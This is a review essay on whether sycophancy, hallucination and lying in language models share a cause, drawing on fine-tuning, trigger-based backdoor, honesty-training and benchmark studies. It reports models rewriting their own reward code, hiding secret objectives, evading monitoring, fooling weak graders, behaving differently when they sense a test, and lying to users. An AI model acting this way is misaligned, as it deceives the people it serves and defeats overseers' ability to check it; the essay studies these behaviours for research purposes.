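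In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer thousands of questions about health, careers and car maintenance as a malicious, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on each character's replies separately. Each character carried over to subjects outside its training data, so a model trained to flatter people about their health also flattered them about their cars.

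They then tied each character to a trigger, such as a rare word at the start of the prompt. Half of the 1,000 training examples had the trigger and a reply in character, and the other half repeated the same questions with no trigger and a normal reply. When the trigger appeared, the chosen trait rose sharply and the other two stayed low. So a model can learn to flatter without learning to make things up or be cruel. But examples marked this clearly may teach a model to keep a trait contained, which ordinary training data wouldn't do.

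An earlier experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, tested whether one kind of misbehaviour escalates to another. It trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded misbehaviour, starting with agreeing with a user's political views. In the final test, the models could rewrite the code that calculated their reward, and in a small share of trials they did. Retraining them to behave well on the early tasks made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. The later training tasks had also rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work, so the models had practised concealment as well as flattery. This limits what the experiment shows about sycophancy alone, though it is often cited as evidence that sycophancy leads to worse behaviour.

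### Training on false answers

Some of the most direct evidence of transfer to lying comes from models trained on wrong answers. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct or flawed answers about code, mathematics and medicine, using datasets from *Persona Vectors*, then tested the resulting models on parts of the MASK lying benchmark. In one case, a model that believed a product contained harmful substances told customers that the product was healthy.

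Training on flawed mathematics lowered the honesty score on one MASK task from 56.9 to 34.3, and training on flawed medical answers lowered it from 55.1 to 38.0. Training on insecure code lowered the score on a disinformation task from 71.2 to 36.8, although training on flawed mathematics raised it. Wrong sums don't show a model how to mislead customers, so the drop on the MASK task after training on them looks like transfer from stating falsehoods to lying.

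The same study used a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, which counts cases where a model's reasoning matches its belief but its final answer contradicts that belief, so lower figures are better. One category covers sycophancy and another covers strategic deception.

| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 23.3% |
| Correct code | 12.5% | 23.7% |
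| Badly flawed code | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| Correct mathematics | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Badly flawed mathematics | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Correct medical answers | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Badly flawed medical answers | 25.6% | 35.6% |
| Ordinary instructions and answers | 27.9% | 33.3% |

The evidence that training on false answers makes models more sycophantic is much weaker than the evidence that it lowers their honesty on MASK. Flawed data raised both sycophancy and deception in all three subjects (the first seven rows), but ordinary instruction data with nothing wrong in it raised both scores almost as much (the last row). In Qwen2.5 7B, the same kind of harmless data lowered the sycophancy score from 69.8% to 7.0%. Judging from the percentages, each category probably had only about 45 test cases, so a rise of ten points is four or five cases.

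A similar experiment on a larger model supports the link with lying. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from zero to 40.7%, and honesty on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then steered the damaged model with an honesty direction taken from the original. Two versions of the method raised honesty to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its level before the damage, but lowered the misaligned share only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Dishonesty and the other misbehaviour therefore seem to be connected but partly separate. If they had a single cause, raising honesty above its original level should have removed more of the other misbehaviour.

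Training on bad advice doesn't always have these effects. Su and colleagues also trained their two models on incorrect advice with no character attached, and found almost no misalignment, although the models' general knowledge got worse. Their models were smaller, and they counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical, not if it was merely wrong. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds that the misalignment is broad but uneven from question to question. A single character that takes over everywhere should produce a more even result. The model's activations before narrow fine-tuning also partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards.

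*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that small amounts of flawed data make models broadly dishonest. But its experiments are so similar to those in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* that they add little independent support.

### Training models to be warm

Developers rarely train models to flatter, but many try to make them friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested how this affects other behaviours. They took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer tone without changing its content. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

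The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after allowing for differences between models and tasks, was 7.4 points. When the user also stated a false belief, as in "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user sounded sad but stated no belief, the gap was 11.9 points.

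So warmth raised both factual errors and agreement with false beliefs, as we would expect if they shared a cause. Around two-thirds of the 11-point gap appeared even when the user had expressed no belief. The other four points or so depended on the user making a claim the model could agree with, so they are sycophancy in the strict sense.

It's less clear that the other errors are hallucinations as defined here, because the study didn't test what each model knew. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, though the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models apparently kept most of their knowledge, so they could probably still have given the correct answer in many of the cases they newly got wrong. One warm model, asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, apologised for "the mix-up earlier" and told the user "You're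 absolutely right". It then wrongly named John Swinney, who took over the job that year.

Ibrahim and colleagues took more care than most to rule out other explanations. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from three points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Prompting two models to be warm, without training them, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

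Overlap in the training data is harder to rule out. The instructions for the warm rewrites asked for reassurance and for validation of the user's feelings, and a model could easily extend that validation from feelings to beliefs. The study shows that a friendly style can bring both sycophancy and errors. Its disinformation questions came from MASK, but the researchers scored the answers against the truth rather than against each model's beliefs, so the study didn't test whether the warm models lied more.

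### Rewarding agreement directly

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, explicitly rewarded Qwen3-8B for sycophancy. The model earned one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost one for contradicting it, and earned up to half a point more for confident language. Sahoo then measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, on 1,000 ordinary questions. The error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain.

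If the training made the model more sycophantic, this result suggests that sycophancy can increase without affecting confidence in other answers. But Sahoo's report doesn't measure how sycophantic the model became, and the training may not have had that effect. Before the training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled conversations, and Sahoo suggests that it resisted the new reward.

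In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether sycophancy leads to lying. They fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic and found that misalignment rose by less than five percentage points on a set of tests that included lying tasks and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The models also became more sensitive to signs that they were being tested.

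Baek and colleagues use this to question tests of deception in general. They suggest that a model may misbehave in an experiment because it recognises a test and gives AI researchers the striking result they seem to want. When a prompt told the models that they were talking to real users, the models still classed 15–55% of the conversations as tests. Text in the style of a research paper raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points. If Baek and colleagues are right, some of what researchers count as lying is sycophancy towards the researchers, and training that made a model more sycophantic would seem to make it lie more, even if its ordinary lying hadn't changed.

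*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* came closer to training for approval by simulating conversations with ordinary and biased users and training the assistant on their feedback. When 10% of the users were biased, the assistant became noticeably less honest. This fits the idea that training a model to please users can teach it to lie, but the users were simulated, and their biased opinions were part of the training data.

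Training against sycophancy could test the same links in reverse, but researchers seldom measure the other behaviours. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to give the same answer whether or not the user favours a wrong option. It measures how often they choose the user's option and how many ordinary multiple-choice questions they get right. Neither score would show a change in lying, and a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of whether a model invents facts when it could abstain. Pandey's anti-sycophancy training left the shared circuit almost intact, so it gives no reason to expect a change in lying either.

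### Rewarding abstention and calibration

If guessing comes from tests that give no credit for "I don't know", changing the reward should reduce it. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The training method compares several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely, is

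advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model tries a question four times, abstaining twice and guessing wrongly twice. Under TruthRL, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong guess gets −1. Under a scheme that scores everything except a right answer as −1, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model instead abstains twice and answers correctly twice, the TruthRL rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and each abstention gets an advantage of −1. TruthRL therefore trains the model to abstain on questions it always gets wrong and to answer those it can get right.

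With search results in the prompt, TruthRL training cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong answers on a factual benchmark from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its rate of right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The right-or-wrong scheme produced more right answers (60.3%) but left 39.5% wrong, because the model stopped abstaining. On the hardest questions, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time. Its error rate on school mathematics also fell slightly, from 16.3% to 12.7%, although it was trained only on factual questions.

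Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* along with each answer. The reward was

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it says 30%, but loses 0.27 if it says 90%. In general, a model that honestly reports a chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average. It does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being honest about its doubts.

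After this training, Qwen2.5 7B had a calibration error of 0.03 on the type of question it had practised, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for right answers. Accuracy was about the same. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 for the base model. So calibration partly carries over to new subjects, but the model still sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

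The main results of both studies cover only accuracy, abstention and confidence. Neither includes a user who insists on a wrong answer or a model with a reason to mislead. The one-cause view and its rivals make different predictions about how a model trained to say "I don't know" would respond to such a user. If a general tendency to say whatever satisfies the listener causes both guessing and agreeing, the model should also yield less to users. But a model that has become more aware of its own ignorance might rely on users more, because their guesses are better than nothing. Researchers could test this with little extra work by adding "I think the answer is Sydney" to the questions they already use.

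### Rewarding honest admissions

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to be honest about its own conduct by fine-tuning it on 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In a travel-booking task, for example, it had to choose a particular airline even though the flights cost far more. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 consistently denied having a hidden objective. The retrained model nearly always admitted it. It wrongly confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no hidden objective, so it hadn't simply learned to confess whenever asked. Questioning recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the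 task.

The training carried over surprisingly far, from admitting a mistake in a quiz to disclosing a secret plan, which suggests that honesty about oneself is a fairly general skill. But the retrained model, though more honest under questioning, still carried out its hidden objectives about as often and still evaded monitoring while doing so. It may also have disclosed more partly because it had become less obedient to the instruction to keep the secret.

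*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a related idea, applied to a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is prompted to write a separate report, called a confession, stating which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one and what it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

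In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong, and its reasoning shows that it knew they might be. In its confession, it said that it had failed. Across tests designed to provoke cheating, scheming, hallucination and broken instructions, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to confess in more than a fifth of those.

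The most useful evidence on a shared cause comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, and their true accuracy fell. During the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. The answers and confessions had separate rewards, and the model learned to behave differently in each. If a single level of honesty governed everything a model writes, both should have improved or worsened together.

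OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. It also finds that most failures to confess came from real confusion, such as a mistake the model hadn't noticed. Hallucination therefore limits what honesty training can do, because a model can't confess to an error it has no way of recognising.

### Other explanations for transfer

A behaviour can disappear because the training has broken the model. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, one training run reduced a small model's sycophancy to exactly zero, but its two accuracy scores fell from 76% and 96% to about 50%. A model can get that score on balanced true-or-false questions by always giving the same answer, and such a model never changes its answer to please a user. A lie test might also have shown an improvement, since a model with no usable beliefs can't contradict them.

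Milder damage can look like transfer in the other direction. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on a specialised subject can make a model worse at admitting ignorance, even though its internal states still distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Almost any extra training might therefore increase confident errors, whatever behaviour it was meant to change. The cold models in the warmth study address this problem, as do the models trained on correct answers in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* and the neutral comparison in Sahoo's study.

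Which model writes the training answers can matter as much as what the answers are about. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tried to make Chinese models more honest about censored topics by training them on examples of honesty. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers used as a control, also produced high honesty scores. The gain almost vanished when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the Alpaca answers. The researchers think the original answers may have passed on the values of the Western model that wrote them. OLMo 3 similarly picked up a habit of capitulating from its training data. If a strong model writes both the honest answers and the firm ones, a student model may copy both habits even if they are unrelated.

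These problems are worst for lying, which also has the fewest results. To see whether more lying brings more sycophancy or hallucination, researchers would first have to train a model to lie. Smith and colleagues warn that fine-tuning shapes what a model does more than what it believes, so it may teach only a reflex of giving false answers in certain situations. A model with that reflex would fail a lie test without having learned to mislead anyone, and researchers would have little reason to expect it to become more sycophantic or hallucinate more. They could check for this by varying whether a false answer could deceive the listener, as Shkolnikov did with the insider tip, and measuring sycophancy and hallucination only in models whose lying depends on whether the listener could be deceived.

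## How each behaviour changes as models become more capable

Successive model releases show how sycophancy, hallucination and lying have changed as models improved. The comparison is rougher than in a training experiment, which compares two versions of one model, because developers change many things between releases. If the three behaviours share one cause that grows with capability, all three should become more common with each generation.

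### What each view predicts

If training for approval drives all three behaviours, harder optimization against graders who make mistakes should strengthen all three. But a more capable model has fewer failures to hide. Suppose a coding model fails at 50 tasks in 100 and covers up a fifth of its failures, while its successor fails at only 10 but covers up four-fifths of them. The first model hides 10 failures and the second hides 8, so the total falls even though the rate of covering up is four times as high. The approval view therefore predicts that harder optimization will make a model mislead people more often when the truth would score worse, but not necessarily that the total number of falsehoods will rise. It also predicts that a behaviour will decline if graders get better at spotting it.

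On the separate-causes view, each behaviour should follow its own driver. For hallucination, if we ignore lucky guesses,

share of questions answered wrongly = share the model can't answer × share of those on which it guesses.

Hallucination should fall as models learn more and guess less. Assuming every guess is wrong, a model that lacks 40% of the answers and guesses on nine-tenths of those questions is wrong on 36% of all questions. If its successor lacks 20% and guesses on half of those, it is wrong on 10%. Sycophancy should depend on how each developer trains its models, so it could rise at one company while falling at another. Lying should depend on how convincingly a model can lie, which improves with capability, and on its incentives to lie, which depend on how people train and use it.

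The two-group view predicts that sycophancy about facts will rise and fall with lying, because in both cases the model contradicts something it has learned. Hallucination should change independently of both.

| View | Hallucination | Sycophancy about facts | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared pressure | Rises where guesses fool the grader | Rises where agreement fools the grader | Rises where lies fool the grader |
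| Separate causes | Falls as models learn more and abstain more | Follows the training recipe | Depends on incentives and skill |
| Two groups | Independent of the other two | Moves with lying | Moves with sycophancy |

A fall in sycophancy, hallucination and lying together wouldn't tell us much about whether they share a cause, because either better graders or three unrelated improvements could produce it. A rise in one behaviour and a fall in another, in the same models, would tell us more.

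### Size, date and reinforcement learning

The newest models have usually been trained with more computation and more reinforcement learning than their predecessors, and many are larger. Their training text is also newer, and their developers have adjusted the training methods after complaints about earlier models. A trend line against release date combines the effects of all these changes.

Pandey compared two 70B Llama models with the same base model and found that the newer one was much less sycophantic. The difference must come from post-training, but a chart of sycophancy against release date would misleadingly make it look like the effect of general progress. Early studies disagreed about whether larger models were more sycophantic.

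The best evidence on release dates comes from Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, who repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Eight developers had released these models between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line and compared its value in September 2026 with the original result:

relative effect = effect in September 2026 / effect in the original study.

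A finding counts as expired if its relative effect is 0.2 or less. Twenty-two findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened. A finding can expire even if some models still show it strongly, because the rule uses the trend across all the models.

Research often appears too late to describe current models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the typical model was 15.6 months old when the results went online. In 2026, 69% of the comparisons tested models at least a year old, up from 16% in 2023. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives the example of a PLOS One article from April 2026 that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question, but tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

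### Hallucination: knowledge and guessing

Invented citations are the clearest case of improvement. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that several, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented a citation, though some others still invented them. Turner describes the rate for frontier models as at or near zero.

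Other kinds of invention have been more persistent. Models still hallucinate in niche fields and invent names for software packages, though less than before. We would expect this from the mathematics of Kalai and colleagues, since a model has most trouble with facts that appear rarely in its training text. Newer models may invent fewer citations because they are readier to leave them out, rather than because they know more of them. Naboulsi's open models invented far more citations after post-training than before it, so turning a base model into an assistant doesn't by itself reduce invented citations.

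In early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than its earlier o1, although they were more capable in other ways. The SimpleQA results given earlier, which separate guessing from missing knowledge, suggest how this can happen.

| Model (2025) | No right answer | Guessed on those | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76% | 99% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 78% | 33% | 26% |

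The later model gave a third as many wrong answers entirely because it abstained more often. Greater knowledge can't explain the drop, since the model also got slightly fewer questions right. Reinforcement learning can make models abstain more or less often. Shi, Zhao and Song found that rewarding only right answers made models abstain less, and that adding some unanswerable problems to the training reversed the effect. The amount of reinforcement learning therefore predicts little about how often a model will abstain unless we know how "I don't know" is rewarded.

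A study by UNESCO and University College London gives better evidence about knowledge because it compares the same models in different languages, which keeps size, release date and training fixed. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that models answered 88.6% of climate questions correctly in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. The error rate in Swahili was nearly double that in English. Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) reports that the researchers attribute such gaps to the amount and quality of training text in each language. The pattern of errors fits the idea that they follow gaps in knowledge, although some of the extra errors may come from misreading the question, which is not hallucination.

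The same study shows why falling error rates on familiar questions don't mean that hallucination is disappearing. The best models answered 88–96% of textbook questions correctly, but the strongest scored only 71–77% when they had to decide whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. When asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, the models averaged 33.8%, against 33.3% for random guessing. As models improve, people ask them harder questions, and a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will continue to hallucinate on those.

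Trends can also reverse, so extrapolating from smaller models can give the wrong prediction. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was for a time a standard example of models getting worse as they grew. Asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a weak model may say something irrelevant, while a larger one has learned what people usually say and repeats the myth. Ren and colleagues recount that scores fell at first as models grew, because larger models repeated misconceptions more often, but rose again with still larger models.

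### Sycophancy: short tests and long arguments

Queen and Zou found that six of the eleven findings they tested on sycophancy and deception no longer hold, including the finding that models abandon right answers when challenged. But models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers is now stronger than in the original study.

The expiry is hard to reconcile with newer tests that press models for longer. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had one language model play a stubborn, mistaken user and argue with another for up to 25 turns. Each conversation opened with a question that assumed something false. The simulated user then replied to each answer, choosing from 24 tactics that included appeals to emotion, bad logic and plain contradiction. A judge scored each answer from 4 (firmly right) to 0. A model scored 0 only if it stated the false claim in its own voice, as a general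 truth and without qualification, so softer concessions didn't count as giving in.

Tang and colleagues' main rates include cases where the model missed the false assumption from the start. To separate ignorance from yielding, the last two columns below cover only the questions on which the model's first reply was right.

| Model | Missed the error at first | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
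|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 23% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 40% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 46% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 48% | 97% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 37% | 32% | 84% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 37% | 32% | 81% |

The large commercial models miss far fewer errors than the small open ones, but they aren't consistently better at keeping a right answer under pressure. Within five turns, three of the four gave up a larger share of their right answers than OLMo did. The comparison is rough, because OLMo probably got only the easier questions right and was given only the last ten turns of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its score. Still, the last two columns don't improve along with the first, as they should if ignorance and yielding had one cause that shrinks with capability.

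Several explanations could reconcile these results with Queen and Zou's. Tang and colleagues point out that earlier tests mostly used a single reply or a short series of rebuttals. Developers may have fixed what those tests measure, so that models now resist a bare "Are you sure?" but still give in to prolonged pleading. Tang and colleagues also got substantially more collapses with adaptive pressure than with scripts written in advance. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving in, and models weakened their position in 44% of the turns that used one.

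The content of the challenge also matters. After a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, *Who Flips?* gave it a coherent argument for a wrong option, without overt social pressure. Switch rates across seven frontier models ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. Much of this switching is probably persuasion, but such a wide range among models of broadly similar ability suggests that something other than ability determines how easily a model changes its answer.

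The UNESCO study seems to contradict the expiry more directly. Its researchers took answers that 15 models had got right and challenged them, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and made-up evidence. According to Global Issues, every model changed correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement. Kitson instead reports that eight in ten models changed their answers. If the first version is right, the figure shows when models changed their answers but not how often. A model that changed 10 answers in 100 would have changed 8 of them straight away, and a model that changed 90 would have changed 72 straight away. Only the second result would seriously challenge Queen and Zou.

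### Sycophancy and the training recipe

Comparisons between releases fit the idea that sycophancy depends on how a model is trained. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT in which a simulated user developed conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They scored each reply for sycophancy, escalation, support for the delusion and harmful advice, giving more weight to stronger cases. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5. They attribute the drop to OpenAI's choices, but add that GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

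Other comparisons in the same study make it hard to attribute differences in behaviour to capability. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, which software developers use, as in the chat interface. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and ran the other way. When the researchers retested one API model under the same name two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. None of these differences looks like the gradual effect of growing ability, and a company can change the instructions or the version behind a model's name overnight.

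The direction of change also varies between developers. A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* describes a test of nine models, all now old, in which the newer open models were more sycophantic than earlier ones. One of the researchers blamed training that puts helpfulness and friendliness ahead of truth. In the same test, GPT-4o's accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 56% to 27% after three turns of misleading persuasion.

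To isolate the effect of training a model to reason, we can compare two OLMo 3 assistants of the same size in SPINE, one ordinary and one trained to reason. They gave in to false claims of fact about equally often. When the questions assumed a stereotype, the reasoning version ended up endorsing it in 62% of conversations and the ordinary one in 44%. Training OLMo 3 to reason therefore didn't make it firmer, and may have made it less firm on stereotypes. Among the commercial models, the rates of endorsing a stereotype ranged from 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

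The growth in praise best fits the approval view. Two failures that graders can check for, citing sources that don't exist and abandoning right answers, have become rarer. Praise that follows the user's preference has increased, and graders can't look up whether a poem, for example, is good. We would expect this pattern if developers had improved their graders wherever a check was possible and kept optimizing everywhere else. But it rests on one finding out of 50. The other two findings that strengthened were that models used as judges favour their own writing and that models asked for random numbers pick some far more often than others. The random-number finding has no obvious connection with approval, so strengthening alone is weak evidence for any particular cause.

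### Lying and scale

MASK remains the most careful attempt to measure lying across many models. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, each built around a claim known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020 (it was 11.4%). Each example includes neutral questions that establish what the model believes and a human-written prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. A language model then identifies the position each answer takes, and a program compares those positions. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their results matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

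The benchmark was designed to rule out other explanations. No prompt offers new evidence, because that could change the model's belief, and none is obviously fiction. The benchmark also excludes lies of omission, such as keeping quiet about a fault. These rates are for ten leading models in early 2025.

| Developer | Model | Share of examples on which it lied |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
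| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 53.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 48.6% |
| xAI | Grok 2 | 63.0% |

All these models are now obsolete, so the rates describe the early 2025 frontier, not today's. Ren and colleagues' comparison of 27 models is still useful. They ranked the models by the computation used in training and compared that ranking with rankings by accuracy and honesty. The correlation was +0.87 for accuracy, meaning how often the model's belief was true, and −0.60 for honesty, meaning the share of examples without a lie. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but to lie more, so hallucination and lying were probably moving in opposite directions in these models.

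It would be a mistake to conclude that scale makes models more willing to lie. A model with no consistent belief about a claim can't lie about it, and MASK counts such cases as honest. So

lying rate = share of examples on which the model has a belief × share of those beliefs it contradicts.

If a weak model has beliefs about 60% of the claims and a strong one about 90%, and each contradicts half of its beliefs under pressure, the weak model lies 30% of the time and the strong one 45%. The strong model's honesty score is 15 points lower, even though both contradict their beliefs at the same rate. This may explain part of the negative correlation between capability and honesty. A small model may also fail to produce a falsehood because it can't follow the complicated prompt meant to elicit it.

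Comparisons between models from the same company suggest that training affects lying more than size does. DeepSeek made V3 and R1 from the same base model, but gave R1 much more reinforcement learning for reasoning. R1 lied about 11 points less often than V3. This is evidence against the idea that more optimization always increases lying, though the two models' training differed in other ways too.

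*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) used MASK to test smaller models, also from before 2025. Qwen2.5 14B scored 23.4 for honesty, slightly below the 7B version's 27.0. Steering the models towards honesty, by adding a direction to their activations, raised the 14B model's score to 30.1 and the 7B model's to 33.9. The same method raised Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 38.0. Steering adds no knowledge, yet it raised each Qwen model's score by nearly twice the gap between the two sizes.

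In the customer service study described earlier, newer models also lied at very different rates under the same incentives. Differences in ability alone are unlikely to explain this.

### When yielding becomes lying

The two-group view predicts that sycophancy about facts and lying will change together, and SPINE offers some support for the link between them. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning that some of its models write out before answering. At the moment a model gave in, its reasoning still contained the right position in 50–89% of the cases they analysed, depending on the model and question type.

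In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors under the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro maintained for several turns that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, but on the twelfth turn it agreed with the user. Its reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained no correction. This is both sycophancy and lying under the definitions used here.

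That seems to conflict with the experiments of Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, in which a user's false claim had the same effect whether or not the user would see the answer. Persuasion explained those results better than politeness. The results may differ because the model has different evidence in each case. A single confident claim is evidence, though often poor evidence. By the twelfth turn of an argument with a stubborn user, the model has been given no good reason to change its answer, but the conversation shows that the user won't be satisfied with the truth. Models may therefore mostly be persuaded in short tests and mostly be humouring the user in long ones.

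Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is choosing to please the user, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A model can mention the right position in its reasoning while weighing it against the user's, as people do when they change their minds. The traffic-light case is convincing because the model also calls its agreement a lie in its reasoning. Counting cases like that one would measure sycophantic lying better than counting every case in which the right answer appears in the reasoning.

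Even so, the link is between behaviours in the same reply, while the two-group view needs a link between trends. To test that view, researchers would have to measure both behaviours across a series of releases and check whether the models that improved on one also improved on the other. They would also have to separate short challenges from long ones, since models seem to handle short challenges better than they used to but still handle long ones unreliably.

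### Why less detected lying may not mean less lying

A fall in invented citations is easy to interpret because anyone can look up whether a work exists. Inventing more plausible titles wouldn't lower the count, because the works still wouldn't exist. The model must either know more or decline to give citations more often, and both changes help someone checking references.

A model that lies can also affect how many of its lies a test catches. If a model lies in 40 conversations out of 100 and the test catches 90% of the lies, it records 36. If the next model lies in 60 but the test catches only half, it records 30. The recorded number falls by a sixth even though lying has increased by half. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional model Agent-3 is caught lying less often as its training continues, which could mean either that it has become more honest or that it has become better at lying.

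A model's score could also fall without the model becoming more honest. It might answer evasively, which MASK doesn't count as a lie, or leave out the awkward fact instead of denying it, which MASK doesn't measure. It might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. The models that Baek and colleagues studied often classed conversations as tests even when the prompt said the users were real, so a capable model may have a fair idea of when it is being tested.

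Errors by the automatic judge matter more as the true rate falls. A judge that matches human labels 86% of the time can distinguish a model that lies 63% of the time from one that lies 27% of the time, but it can't show that a model has improved from 6% to 3%, because the judge's errors could account for the whole difference.

Researchers can reduce the problem by planting known lies in each new model, estimating what share of them a test catches, and correcting the recorded rate. In *Spilling the Beans*, the researchers knew when the model was lying about its hidden objective because they had given it that objective. In the example above, dividing 36 by 0.9 gives 40 and dividing 30 by 0.5 gives 60, which recovers the true increase. The correction fails if lies a model tells on its own are harder to catch than planted ones, as they probably would be for a skilled liar. Invented citations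 don't pose this difficulty, because a librarian can search for a title equally well whoever invented it.

### What to watch

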